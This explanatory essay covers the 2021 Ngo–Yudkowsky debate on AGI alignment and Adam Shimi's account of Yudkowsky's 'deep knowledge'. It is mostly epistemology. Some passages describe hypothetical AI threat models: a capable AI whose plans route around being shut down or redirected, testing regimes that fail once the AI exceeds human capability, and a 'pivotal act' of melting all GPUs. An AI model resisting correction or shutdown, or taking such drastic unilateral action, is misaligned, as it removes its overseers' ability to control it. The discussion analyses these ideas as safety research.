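# Deep and shallow knowledge: Adam Shimi's reading of Eliezer Yudkowsky's epistemology

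## What did Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2021?

In 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. They disagreed about how hard it is to align an AI system, meaning to get it to pursue what its makers intend. They also disagreed about method. Yudkowsky drew on a very general theory of how minds work, and Ngo wanted to know what that theory had successfully predicted. After reading the debate, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi distinguished deep knowledge from shallow knowledge. Deep knowledge, which Yudkowsky relies on when he reasons about AI, is a compressed understanding of causes that is useful mainly for ruling ideas out. Shallow knowledge is a trend or likeness that someone extends to new cases without a model of what causes it.

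Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the discussion site LessWrong. He also wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, then worked as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. Ngo next spent a year on a doctorate comparing the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence, and dropped it in 2021 to work on AI governance at OpenAI.

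Ngo and Yudkowsky typed to each other in a private chat room while Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated. The first dialogue took two sessions, on 5 and 8 September 2021, and the second followed on 14 September. MIRI (2021) published the second transcript on 18 November, after publishing the first earlier that month. Both are nearly unedited. In a preface, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise him as having a "main idea", because what he ends up talking about depends on where the other person gets stuck.

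### Expected utility and the money pump

Much of the dispute concerned expected utility theory. According to this theory, a coherent agent acts as if it gives every outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome (the utility) and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability under that option.

Suppose a farmer can harvest a crop worth 60 today or wait a week, when it will be worth 100 if the weather holds and 10 if it hails. With a 30% chance of hail, waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, so the farmer waits. With a 50% chance, it falls to 55, and the farmer should harvest today. The options tie when the chance of hail is about 44%. A farmer who has never heard of utility may still switch near that point, and the words "as if" in the definition cover such a farmer.

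One family of arguments for behaving this way is based on what can happen to agents that don't. Suppose a woman prefers an apple to a pear, an orange to an apple, and a pear to an orange, and will pay $1 for each swap to the fruit she prefers. She starts with a pear and $100. She pays a dollar for the apple, another for the orange and a third to get a pear again, which leaves her with a pear and $97. After 33 rounds of this, which is called a money pump, she has a pear and $1. Yudkowsky's own example was an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples.

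Banning circular preferences gives only a consistent ranking of outcomes. To get numbers that an agent can multiply by probabilities, the theorems need further conditions on how it treats gambles, and people dispute those conditions more than they dispute the ban. A money pump also works only on an agent that actually receives the right series of offers. Yudkowsky trusted the whole set of coherence theorems, which he thought all pointed to the same structure. He thought argument alone would not convey this, so he suggested that Ngo take choices that supposedly could not obey expected utility, work out how to pump money from whoever makes them, and do this a few dozen times.

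### Why the theory mattered for alignment

Yudkowsky thought that training an AGI on hard enough problems would make it approximate an expected utility maximiser, roughly as a cat does, without anyone writing a utility function into it. The training would remove the waste that money pumps exploit, because the system's parts would have to stop working against each other. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and over time they come to work together towards catching mice, though perhaps no single part of the brain is searching for a plan. Yudkowsky called the general pattern consequentialism, by which he meant choosing actions based on what they lead to, whether or not the agent thinks of it that way.

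He tied this to alignment through the idea of a pivotal act. Once a few groups have AGI, he expected them to have between three months and two years before so many others had it that one of them would destroy the world. Somebody would have to use an early AGI to prevent that, and this use was the pivotal act. His usual example, which he said he did not actually plan, was to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. To find a workable plan for anything on that scale, a system has to search through possible courses of events for ones that end in the required result. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the strength of that search, regardless of what carried it out. He asked Ngo to picture a mindless time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips, which he thought would be just as lethal.

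Soares used a different analogy, which MIRI reproduces in its index to the conversations. He compared a plan that can hit a narrow and distant target to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and corrects for mirrors. Trying to shut the AI down is like scattering the beam, and trying to change the AI's aim is like putting up mirrors. The AI's makers want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except these.

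Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very hard. He hoped for systems somewhat above human level that understand the world well without pursuing large goals in it, and that could do much of the alignment research themselves. He proposed a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and writes down the best plan for it. He argued that such a system reasons about consequences without choosing its own outputs for the sake of their consequences. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent design and perhaps a somewhat safer one. But he objected that if someone gives the planner the real situation as its "hypothetical", the result is the dangerous system, even though nothing inside the planner has changed.

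In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky used the word "deep" when discussing machines. He described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. He thought humans work differently. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and humans with the same genes later built nuclear power plants. He inferred that some problem-solving patterns are deep, meaning that a mind that has them for one task has them for a great many others. He compared this to how a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not its makers wanted that. He thought an AI good enough at science would, by default, be close to one good at taking over the world.

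Ngo doubted that intelligence and the pursuit of goals were so tightly linked. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for his side, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of goals. He suggested that human ambition might owe more to evolution in a harsh and competitive setting than to intelligence. He also thought a system could have a limited ability to plan in the world, like an agent that ran experiments well for a few days and then lost track of what it was doing. Yudkowsky conceded that a system with enough memorised patterns and enough search might prove a hard mathematical theorem without thinking deeply, but he saw no way to save the world with a theorem.

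Yudkowsky expected to find these deep patterns, or deep cognition, inside an AGI, whereas deep knowledge in Shimi's sense is something a person has. The two are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky claimed to have deep knowledge about deep cognition. He said that he had a deep theoretical grasp of what different mental tasks have in common, and that people who lack it will predictably imagine those tasks to be more separable than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance also biases people the other way, because they tend to lump different abilities together as long as nobody knows the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or the brain areas that serve them, and so would assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. The exchange didn't settle which bias was larger, and neither man had a way to measure it.

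### The argument over predictions

On 14 September Ngo said that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on consequentialism, as he had earlier on recursive self-improvement (an AI improving its own design, which makes it better at improving itself again). Yudkowsky replied that his critics in effective altruism, a movement to which many of the people around the debate belonged, had no experience of using a simple generalisation that extends to cases nobody had in mind. Ngo then asked how much the predictive successes of expected utility theory in economics count in its favour, if it is that sort of generalisation.

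Yudkowsky thought economics was far too narrow a place to look for evidence. He called the Apollo programme "much deeper evidence for Utility", because natural selection had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savannah and they also went to the moon. Nothing in the ancestral environment rewarded spaceflight, so whatever got people to the moon must be general. The moon landing is good evidence that a mind shaped in one setting can solve problems in a very different one. It is weaker evidence for expected utility in particular, since language and accumulated culture could also explain it.

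Ngo said that he had asked for successful predictions, and Yudkowsky answered that there are few, because people have usually already noticed by shallower means whatever a deep theory implies about everyday life. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist who announces that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic named Simplicio objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates. The psychologist explains that he meant orgasms, and Simplicio dismisses the claim as too obvious and not made in advance. Yudkowsky argued that Simplicio fails to imagine the alternatives, such as organisms that want things associated with rolling down hills. Evolutionary theory explains why organisms want sex instead, and he said that no other theory of the mind specifically implies this.

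Ngo accepted that most predictions of a powerful theory won't be new. But biologists have also drawn novel predictions from evolution, and he thought expected utility theory should yield them too if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky then predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and possible courses of events. It will also tend to divide limited resources among competing plans by, roughly, multiplying those weights. Since this was the claim in dispute, Ngo again asked for predictions that had already succeeded.

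So Yudkowsky offered the plain facts that people's wants differ in strength, that they expect some events more than others, and that they tend to choose whatever will probably get them what they are after. If a regulation stops someone from making money, for example, that person will look for a way around it. He granted that none of these were advance predictions, but insisted that his fears about alignment rested on nothing more exotic.

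Ngo replied, "Any theory can do that." Yudkowsky called this false. He said that any theory can seem to fit the past when someone derives its consequences badly, but that some theories fit much better than others when the derivations are valid. Ngo said that they were arguing about exactly this question of whether Yudkowsky had derived his conclusions validly. I think Ngo had the better argument here. Yudkowsky's principle is sound, but to apply it you have to know already that the derivation is valid. His plain facts are evidence against the idea that minds work without preferences or expectations. They are much weaker evidence for expected utility theory over similar views, such as the everyday belief that people have stronger and weaker wants and act on them.

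Ngo worried that when a theory fits the known data beautifully, people overestimate how far the data favour it, as they have throughout history. He said that science's remedy, falsifiable prediction, "seems like approximately the only reliable way to avoid it". Yudkowsky seemed to him unconcerned that nobody had tested expected utility theory this way. Ngo saw evolutionary psychology as a mixed example, because many people have misapplied it and, without advance predictions, it is very hard to tell who has. Yudkowsky replied that people use the lack of a good enough advance prediction as an excuse to reject evolutionary psychology, and to reject some very predictable ways for AGI to kill everyone. He asked what a theory as simple as expected utility theory could predict that no other theory would, and how anyone should be able to show it is true in the worlds where it is. Ngo had no specific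 test to propose. He expected deep theories to shed light in unexpected places, and said he was unsure whether expected utility theory was deep or shallow.

Yudkowsky said there are only two major data points on general optimisation processes, natural selection and humans. In his view, people can either reason as carefully as possible about what each theory implies for those two, even though everyone has already seen how they turned out, or profess modesty and go on using unstated theories with full confidence. But Ngo thought that having so little data made it a serious omission that nobody had used the theory to make successful predictions about the two available cases. Later in the session, Yudkowsky accused Ngo of applying this standard selectively. When Ngo asked for his biggest disagreement with an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how fast AI will advance, Yudkowsky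 wondered whether Ngo had thought to demand detailed predictions from the theories in that essay too.

They came closest to a shared test case when Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability are deep fundamental theories. Ngo said they were, and that all of them had led to very successful novel predictions. When asked for an example from probability, he named most applications of the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve, given mild conditions, whatever the individual quantities look like. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, for instance, you have about a 96% chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads.

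In that case, Yudkowsky said, he should be able to count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory, including those for optimal stopping (deciding when to stop searching and take the best offer). He thought this argument was "cheap and indeed invalid", and that it didn't address the main question of whether such structures appear inside AGIs. Ngo found the examples better than nothing but unsatisfying.

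Expected utility is less like the central limit theorem than Yudkowsky suggested. The theorem is mathematics, so no observation could refute it. It yields a prediction only when combined with a claim about the world that could be false, such as that a person's height is the sum of many small independent causes. The corresponding claim for expected utility would be that hard training produces coherent planners, and in 2021 that claim had no track record. Engineers build a stopping algorithm to maximise expected value, so its success confirms their mathematics but reveals little about what training will produce in a system that nobody designed that way.

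Yudkowsky did not claim certainty. He said he would proceed with very strong confidence if he had a detailed formal theory that had made correct advance predictions. Without one, he says that it looks like X and stays on the lookout for a miracle, meaning a favourable surprise that his model does not lead him to expect. If the subject had been thermodynamics, he would have told Ngo that the proposal was a perpetual motion machine and ended the conversation. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who guesses which way is north and walks, but would be wrong to walk as confidently as if he had a map. In the first dialogue he had said that his model of intelligence rules out very little in principle. He also repeatedly corrected Ngo's summaries for sounding too certain. He objected to an unqualified "will", accepted Ngo's offer to add "on our current trajectory", and wanted "by default"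 added where Ngo had written that the AI's search process is general.

His overall outlook was still bleak. When Ngo asked how likely it was that a miracle would save humanity, Yudkowsky put the chance below 10%, in large part because he thought people were poorly prepared to make use of one. He allowed for surprises, but he remained far more confident than Ngo.

Ngo protested that he was not recommending helplessness and was himself strongly against "humble ignorance", though less so than Yudkowsky. He saw the missing predictions as a big warning sign, and thought Yudkowsky was denying that such warning signs exist. Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo wanted a public show of humility, which he considered wasted effort. Soares felt that they were going in a circle, and suggested that they had a more basic disagreement about which conclusions a person can justifiably draw from a given set of observations.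 That might be why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated on a few outcomes while Ngo's stayed spread out.

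## How does Shimi explain what Yudkowsky means by deep knowledge?

Shimi also thought that Ngo and Yudkowsky were talking past each other. In comments on the debate, he told Ngo that they had different types of object in mind, so Ngo's questions about predictions didn't fit what Yudkowsky was describing. He still sympathised with Ngo. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky gave readers no way to show the theory wrong. He compared this with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Computer scientists have proved that whole families of techniques cannot settle it, and these results, known as barriers, make it much easier to weed out bad proofs. Shimi suspected that Yudkowsky had something similar in his head for alignment proposals. If Yudkowsky made it explicit, other people could use it and look for flaws in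 it.

Ngo doubted that this would help. He said that the Sequences are already mostly about how to think, and that Yudkowsky had written far less about AI safety itself. He argued that in almost every field, people make progress by working through many concrete problems. Shimi replied that Yudkowsky had already done the concrete work, and that others could judge his intuitions better if they knew where those intuitions came from.

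On 5 December 2021, Shimi published his own attempt to explain what Yudkowsky means by deep knowledge. He estimates that about 70% of the post is quotation. He withheld criticism and looked for the strongest reading that still fitted Yudkowsky's words. Yudkowsky's comment on a draft led him to separate deep knowledge from deep cognition. Because Yudkowsky had a chance to object to the draft, the post is probably close to what he means.

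### Trends and their causes

Shimi found the clearest explanation in a 2008 debate in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson traded dozens of essays about whether a self-improving AI would suddenly leap ahead of everyone else. Hanson reasoned from long-run trends such as Moore's law, which in this debate meant the steady doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys. Yudkowsky worried that such reasoning was "surface", meaning that it assumed a pattern would continue even after a change in whatever produced the pattern.

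Moore's law depends on human engineers, and presumably on how fast they think. Yudkowsky wouldn't have bet against someone who extended the curve from 2008 to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would still be designing the chips. He objected to extending it past the arrival of AI far more capable than any human. Suppose each doubling takes human engineers two years, and AI engineers who think ten times as fast replace them. If thinking is the only bottleneck, the next doubling takes about ten weeks. If half of the two years is spent on building factories and running experiments, which don't speed up, the doubling takes a little over a year. The trend speeds up either way, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the bottlenecks.

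Shimi added the example of a restaurant dish that was excellent on your last 20 visits. If you don't know what makes it good, you can't predict whether it will still be good with a new cook, a new supplier or at a different time of day, or even tell which of these changes should worry you. Once you learn that the seasoning makes it good, you can make a decent guess, but you are then relying on a model of the kitchen rather than on the trend.

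Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2013. The Phillips curve describes a trade-off in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Economists had observed it while the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. If everyone expects 2% inflation and prices rise by 4%, firms earn more for their products while wages lag behind, so they hire more workers. But if the central bank aims for 4% every year, workers come to expect it and bargain for higher wages, and the extra hiring disappears. When the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, expectations adjusted and the curve shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued more generally that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another.

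Yudkowsky recommended causal reasoning for only some problems. When each part of a problem behaves predictably, he thought people can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before, as engineers did for the path of the first moon rocket. When a problem resembles many earlier ones, he thought they do better with the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases went. For example, people can better predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping by recalling when they finished last year, because picturing each trip to the shops makes them too optimistic. But when something is new and its causes have changed, he expected people using the outside view to end up arguing about which past cases are similar. For these problems he recommended the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only when the evidence strongly favors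 one side.

This division doesn't settle the dispute with Hanson. Someone still has to decide when the causes have changed enough to set the outside view aside, and a person with a bad causal model will decide this badly. The Lucas critique gives a reason to distrust a curve, but no way to choose the causal model that should replace it. Hanson told Yudkowsky that if his abstractions didn't connect usefully to the historical record, he had better have other data to connect them to.

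### Ruling things out

A causal model can rule out many outcomes without identifying the one that will happen. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought his understanding might let him say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should halve. In 2013 he expected that even a formal version of his argument about self-improving AI would yield only "a handful of yeses and nos". Shimi bases his emphasis on ruling ideas out on passages like these.

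Yudkowsky usually compares deep knowledge to thermodynamics. A physicist who hears about a perpetual motion machine can dismiss it without studying the gears, because a machine that keeps doing work needs energy from somewhere. In the same way, Yudkowsky dismisses plans to test an AI for bad behaviour and fix whatever turns up. He argued in 2008 that many strategies would seem to work while the AI was less capable than people, but would fail once it was more capable and could bring about the unusual conditions that break them. Shimi's own example is the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an AI can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If that is true, nobody can solve alignment just by making an AI smarter.

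Shimi thought this also explained why Yudkowsky pays so much attention to how people present their proposals. An inventor who announces a perpetual motion machine without mentioning thermodynamics is almost certainly wrong, while one who explains how the machine gets around the usual objection deserves more of a hearing. Shimi read Yudkowsky's debate with Paul Christiano the same way. Christiano kept asking for a prediction, while Yudkowsky concentrated on the parts of Christiano's scenario that he thought couldn't happen.

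Ruling things out can also support a positive conclusion, if only one or a few possibilities remain. Yudkowsky argued this way that self-improving AI would take off rapidly, because he thought history had already refuted most of the regular growth curves without a rapid takeoff. Such an argument can fail if nobody considered the true possibility, or if someone ruled out a possibility too soon. The second mistake is unlikely in thermodynamics, because people have tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines and have always failed, but nobody had a comparable record of attempts to align AGI.

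### Einstein's search for a theory of gravity

At first, Shimi thought general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, was an example of deep knowledge. He had read an early essay in which Yudkowsky defends Einstein for being confident in the theory before astronomers had tested it. He changed his mind after reading *Einstein's Speed*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about how Einstein found the theory.

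Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed room shouldn't be able to tell how fast the room is moving, then looked for a similar principle for acceleration. He also required the new theory, general relativity, to conserve energy and momentum and to agree with special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein had learned from the known laws what physical laws are generally like, and used this to work out the next one. Shimi concluded that this understanding of what a law can look like was the deep knowledge Einstein used to find general relativity.

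Yudkowsky believed that such knowledge must exist because finding the right hypothesis takes so much evidence. Suppose there are a million equally likely theories and exactly one is true. An observation that is twice as likely if a theory is true as if it is false provides one bit of evidence and doubles the theory's odds. The true theory starts at odds of 1 to 999,999. To reach a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, its odds have to grow about 111,000-fold, which takes log₂(111,000) ≈ 16.8 bits. Going from 10% to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, takes another 36-fold increase, which is only 5.2 bits. So a scientist who rightly gives the theory a 10% chance already has about three-quarters of the evidence needed to reach 80%.

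As Shimi pointed out, naming one of the million theories doesn't make it likely. The calculation applies only to a scientist whose 10% is justified, and it doesn't help scientists tell in advance whether theirs is. Yudkowsky inferred that Einstein's was, because Einstein succeeded several times in a row and there were too many possible theories for this to be luck. But Yudkowsky also warned that people remember those who got there first, and that armchair reasoning has often failed. A reader asked what share of the thinkers who tried Einstein's method turned out to be right, and suggested Aristotle, Marx and Freud as failures. Einstein's success shows that the method can work, but without that figure we don't know how often it does.

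Yudkowsky also oversimplified the history when he wrote that Einstein completed years of armchair reasoning without making a mistake that he needed further experimental evidence to correct. A reader of *Einstein's Speed*, whom a commenter on Shimi's post identified as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, pointed out that Einstein took a long detour between 1913 and 1915. One of the main reasons he abandoned it was that his equations gave the wrong motion for Mercury. Someone, probably Yudkowsky, accepted the correction in a reply.

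Einstein's papers support Aaronson's view. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun drifts slowly, and Newton's theory fails to explain about 43 arcseconds of this drift per century. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that Einstein's new equations would explain only 18. In November 1915 Einstein wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that this was one of three reasons he had abandoned those equations. But he had kept them for two years after the calculation, so the wrong number alone hadn't been enough to change his mind. His sense of what a law should look like helped him hold on to a wrong theory before it led him to the right one.

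Shimi accepted that Yudkowsky had probably overstated the case. He still thought that Einstein must have narrowed the search enormously, because a few numbers were then enough to find the right formula among millions. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed about the narrowing, but thought the correction changed what follows from it. Cutting thousands of theories down to four is impressive, but it still leaves a three-in-four chance of picking the wrong one. Going from 4,000 theories to four takes about ten bits of evidence, and choosing among the four takes only two more. Whether anyone should rely on the answer depends on those last two bits. Physicists get many such bits easily, since a theory in which apples fall upwards fails at once. The commenter noted that people who work on AI safety don't get such easy evidence.

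### Compression as a reason for trust

If most constraints on a search are worthless, people need a way to recognise a good one. Shimi thought that Yudkowsky nearly always uses compression for this, meaning that a simple principle lets you derive most of what you already knew without adding special assumptions.

You can derive how long each planet takes to go round the sun from Newton's law of gravity instead of memorising a list. The law implies that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³) ≈ 11.9 Earth years, and it does. The law also covers moons, comets and falling apples. Moore's law is a short description too, but you can derive only the trend itself from it.

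In *Truly Part Of You*, an essay from the Sequences, Yudkowsky turns this into an exercise. He asks himself how he would regenerate a piece of knowledge if someone deleted it from his mind. He thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost only the proofs, but he is less sure he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he lost that too. Anyone who keeps asking this about deeper deletions should eventually reach the few principles that the rest comes from. Shimi's examples include Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws of physics stay the same over time.

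Compression counts as evidence because a simple principle has few parts to adjust, so it is unlikely to give the right answer in many unrelated cases by coincidence. But this reasoning depends on sound derivations, and a person who already knows the answers can choose steps that lead to them without noticing. Ngo had worried about this when he asked for predictions. Shimi granted that "simple" is hard to define, though he thought scientists and mathematicians are fairly good at recognising it. As a partial safeguard, Yudkowsky trusts a complicated argument more if a simple version gives mostly the same answer. His short version of the argument about self-improving AI, "Smart minds build even smarter minds," leaves out how much harder each improvement might be than the last.

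### Can anyone else check it?

One commenter felt that Shimi's post hadn't dealt with the most frustrating part of the debates. Yudkowsky kept telling people that they couldn't understand until they had done the homework, and that he couldn't tell them what the homework was. To the commenter, this amounted to "Trust me." The commenter argued that if Einstein had announced his conclusions and refused to show how he reached them, other physicists should have become only slightly more confident in them, because science largely consists of publishing the homework so that others can find the flaws.

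Shimi said that this same reaction had made him reread Yudkowsky's work, where he found the explanations scattered over 13 years. He believed that Yudkowsky was sincere and had trouble conveying what he knew. Yudkowsky mostly teaches by offering examples and hoping that people will see the pattern, but Shimi thought most smart readers would learn faster if someone first told them what to look for.

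Shimi also proposed a three-step test for a claim of deep knowledge. The first step is to find out which successful hypotheses the claim is supposed to compress. The second is to check whether it describes an underlying cause from which those hypotheses can be derived again. The third is to apply it to other problems and see whether it rules out a decent share of the possible answers. Shimi admitted that this is a lot of work, but said that declining to do it is different from having no way to check.

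Shimi did not apply the check to any of Yudkowsky's theories, and nobody else appears to have published a full attempt. Expected utility theory would be the obvious candidate, but the second part of the check would be difficult. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles in which many people make choices that violate the theory. Yudkowsky could answer that humans only approximate it. The checker would then have to decide whether this is a reasonable allowance or the kind of special assumption that compression is meant to exclude.

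Another commenter was uneasy that Shimi had changed his reading of a passage he quoted, in which Yudkowsky tells readers to keep only beliefs that lead them to anticipate something. Shimi had recently taken the passage to be about predictions, and now took it to be about ruling things out. This reminded the commenter of how believers reinterpret the Bible to fit new evidence. Shimi answered that a prohibition is a real commitment, because a single working perpetual motion machine would refute the ban on them. He agreed that Yudkowsky's parables and dialogues need interpretation, much as literature does. The 2008 debate is better evidence for Shimi's reading than that ambiguous passage, since Yudkowsky explicitly defended loose, qualitative conclusions there. Yudkowsky has evidently held this view for a long time, though that doesn't make it correct.

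In a further objection, a commenter used the distinction against Yudkowsky, who had argued that Ngo's hypothetical planner was dangerous because one small change would turn it into a dangerous agent. The commenter found this argument shallow, since a loaded gun is also one trigger pull away from killing someone. A causal model of the gun would explain which ways of handling it are deadly and why. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky might have deeper reasons than the ones he gave. That may be true, but readers can only assess the reasons he gave, and the two disagreed about whether his argument was deep.

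### Shimi's later work

Shimi doesn't seem to have explicitly revised his account. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), he listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers often rely on but that alignment researchers can't take for granted. Two of them are that researchers can experiment directly on the thing they study, and that they can safely try again after a failure. He argued that researchers couldn't yet experiment on AGI because it didn't exist, and that the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. This helps explain why someone would want deep knowledge about alignment, but it isn't evidence that any particular person who claims to have such knowledge does.

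*The compulsion for pseudo mechanisms*, a 2025 essay apparently also by Shimi, has a different emphasis, warning that people invent causal stories far too readily and usually borrow them from the technology of their day. They have described the brain in turn as a hydraulic machine, a telegraph network, a telephone exchange and a computer. The essay recommends finding stable patterns in the data before looking for the mechanism behind them. Darwin left the mechanism of inheritance open when he developed his theory of evolution, and Mendel worked out rules of inheritance without describing a mechanism.

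Thermodynamics is another of the essay's examples, and an awkward one for the 2021 account. In 1824 Sadi Carnot based his theory of engines on the idea that heat is a substance. Rudolf Clausius later rejected this idea but kept Carnot's central theorem. The pattern survived the failure of the causal story meant to explain it. Thermodynamics, Yudkowsky's favourite example of deep knowledge, therefore owes much of its authority to regularities that physicists had tested in many settings and trusted before they could explain them by the motion of molecules.

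## Can a general theory be trusted about AGI without successful predictions?

Ngo and Yudkowsky continued their argument in the comments under their second transcript. Yudkowsky said that Ngo had grouped together two different kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers who used it to calculate where Neptune should be could have found nothing there. Observations can't refute probability theory, considered as mathematics, in this way. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted this exchange in the log of a later conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky.

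Yudkowsky thought Ngo was asking for proof that expected utility was a powerful abstraction, when he should have been asking how anyone knows that AGIs will end up close to it. He compared this to asking Newton to show some valuable object made using calculus before accepting that calculus could describe the planets. By this distinction, the mathematics of expected utility doesn't need to make successful predictions, but the claim that trained AI systems will fit it still does.

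Ngo replied that he first had to settle whether the abstraction even made sense outside the formal theory it came from. He said that being asked how expected utility theory is wrong about AI felt like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money flows and markets can be turbulent, but there is nothing to refute until somebody defines the viscosity of money. He admitted that he was exaggerating, since he thought consequentialism was an important idea. But he wanted evidence that Yudkowsky's version was more precise than, say, the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, in which beliefs about a market change the market.

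The second dialogue shows why he worried. Ngo said that people don't seem to experience the instinct not to kill as a way of reaching some goal. Yudkowsky answered that people just don't notice the consequentialist structure in themselves. That may be true, but if a theorist can always make this reply, no human behaviour counts against the theory.

Ngo said that a full explanation of the abstraction would be the most reliable evidence. Yudkowsky had found it very hard to give one, so Ngo's "backup plan" was to ask for impressive advance predictions, which he doubted Soros could supply. One commenter suggested a different test, saying that bad grand theories quickly run into counterexamples. For example, someone who sees AGI as the next stage of capitalism has to explain what happens if a single AI ends all competition. Ngo pointed out that a believer could reply, as Marx did, that capitalism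 contains the seeds of its own destruction.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but he was asking what outsiders should believe when they don't have time to absorb and check those intuitions.

Suppose, for illustration, that one grand theory in 20 is right, and that proponents of right and wrong theories are equally sincere. If 60% of right theories and 5% of wrong ones produce a striking novel prediction that succeeds, such a success raises an outsider's confidence from 5% to about 39%, and the lack of one lowers it to about 2%. But if only 10% of right theories ever produce one, the lack of one hardly matters. Yudkowsky was disputing how often right theories produce such successes when he asked how a theory as simple as his could prove itself in the worlds where it is true. Even if he was right about that, the outsider's confidence stays at about 5% until other evidence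 arrives.

### Thermodynamics and its derivation

Several commenters defended Yudkowsky by pointing to thermodynamics. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. Carnot's limit on the share it can turn into work is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures in kelvin, so an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert at most half. One commenter said that if someone showed him an engine that converted 60%, he would look for an unseen source of energy before he doubted thermodynamics, though enough such engines would eventually change his mind. He might find a hidden battery, or a hot side that is really at 750 kelvin.

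Another commenter noted that the Carnot limit covers only heat engines. A fuel cell, which turns chemical energy straight into electricity, can exceed it without breaking any physical law. Shimi made a similar point about AGI. He could doubt that a deep theory suits a particular problem without having to imagine a universe where the theory is false. For example, addition can't be refuted, but it doesn't give the right volume for a mixture of a litre of water and a litre of alcohol, which is slightly less than two litres.

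A commenter called dxu thought thermodynamics deserved more trust than a merely useful abstraction because it follows from something more basic. Energy conservation follows from the symmetry of physical laws over time. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases because the universe began in a very orderly state and nothing requires it to end in one. A critic would have to find a flaw in these derivations, or show that physics lacks the properties they start from, to weaken dxu's confidence. Asking for advance predictions struck dxu as a shortcut. Ngo answered that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because people would also have to accept deep theories linking AGI to capitalism, to symbolic logic and to ethics until somebody refuted each one.

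A derivation is valuable partly because it shows where a law stops holding. The expanding universe doesn't look the same at all times, so physicists don't expect its total energy to stay constant, and light does lose energy as it crosses expanding space. Nobody has a comparable derivation for expected utility, which would start from facts about how people train AI systems and end with the kind of agent they get. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a theory that could predict an AI's effective utility function from its training "would be an important advance".

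The design of language models doesn't supply the missing step either. A model gives every possible next word a score, and a mathematician can treat these scores as utilities. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out further conditions that the scores must meet before they count as stable preferences. For example, a model should be equally likely to choose an option whether it is labeled A or B. Researchers have to test whether a given model meets these conditions.

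### Wentworth's bacteria

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who, like Yudkowsky, favored such theories, gave Ngo the kind of prediction he had asked for, in this case about bacteria. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into substance B using one unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in the cell, and can turn B back into A without using any. If it runs both reactions at once, it ends up where it started but with less ATP.

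If A has a value of 5, B 7 and ATP 1, making B uses up 6 and yields 7, so the cell should allow it. Turning B back into A uses up 7 and yields 5, so the cell should suppress that reaction. If the surroundings fill up with B, its value might drop to 3. Making B would then use up 6 and yield 3, while turning it back into A would use up 3 and yield 5, so the cell should switch reactions. No values allow both reactions at once, because B would have to be worth at least as much as A and ATP together, and A at least as much as B, which would make ATP worthless. Running both would be the chemical equivalent of a money pump. Wentworth predicted that a single set of values would fit all the reactions a cell is running at a given moment, however many there are.

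This example involves no uncertainty, so it tests only the utility half of the theory. Wentworth sketched an extension to organisms that store resources. Suppose that one winter in five is harsh, and a gram of fat is worth 10 in a harsh winter and 1 in a mild one. A stored gram is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 on average. If the animal also stores something else, how it manages that store should imply the same one-in-five chance.

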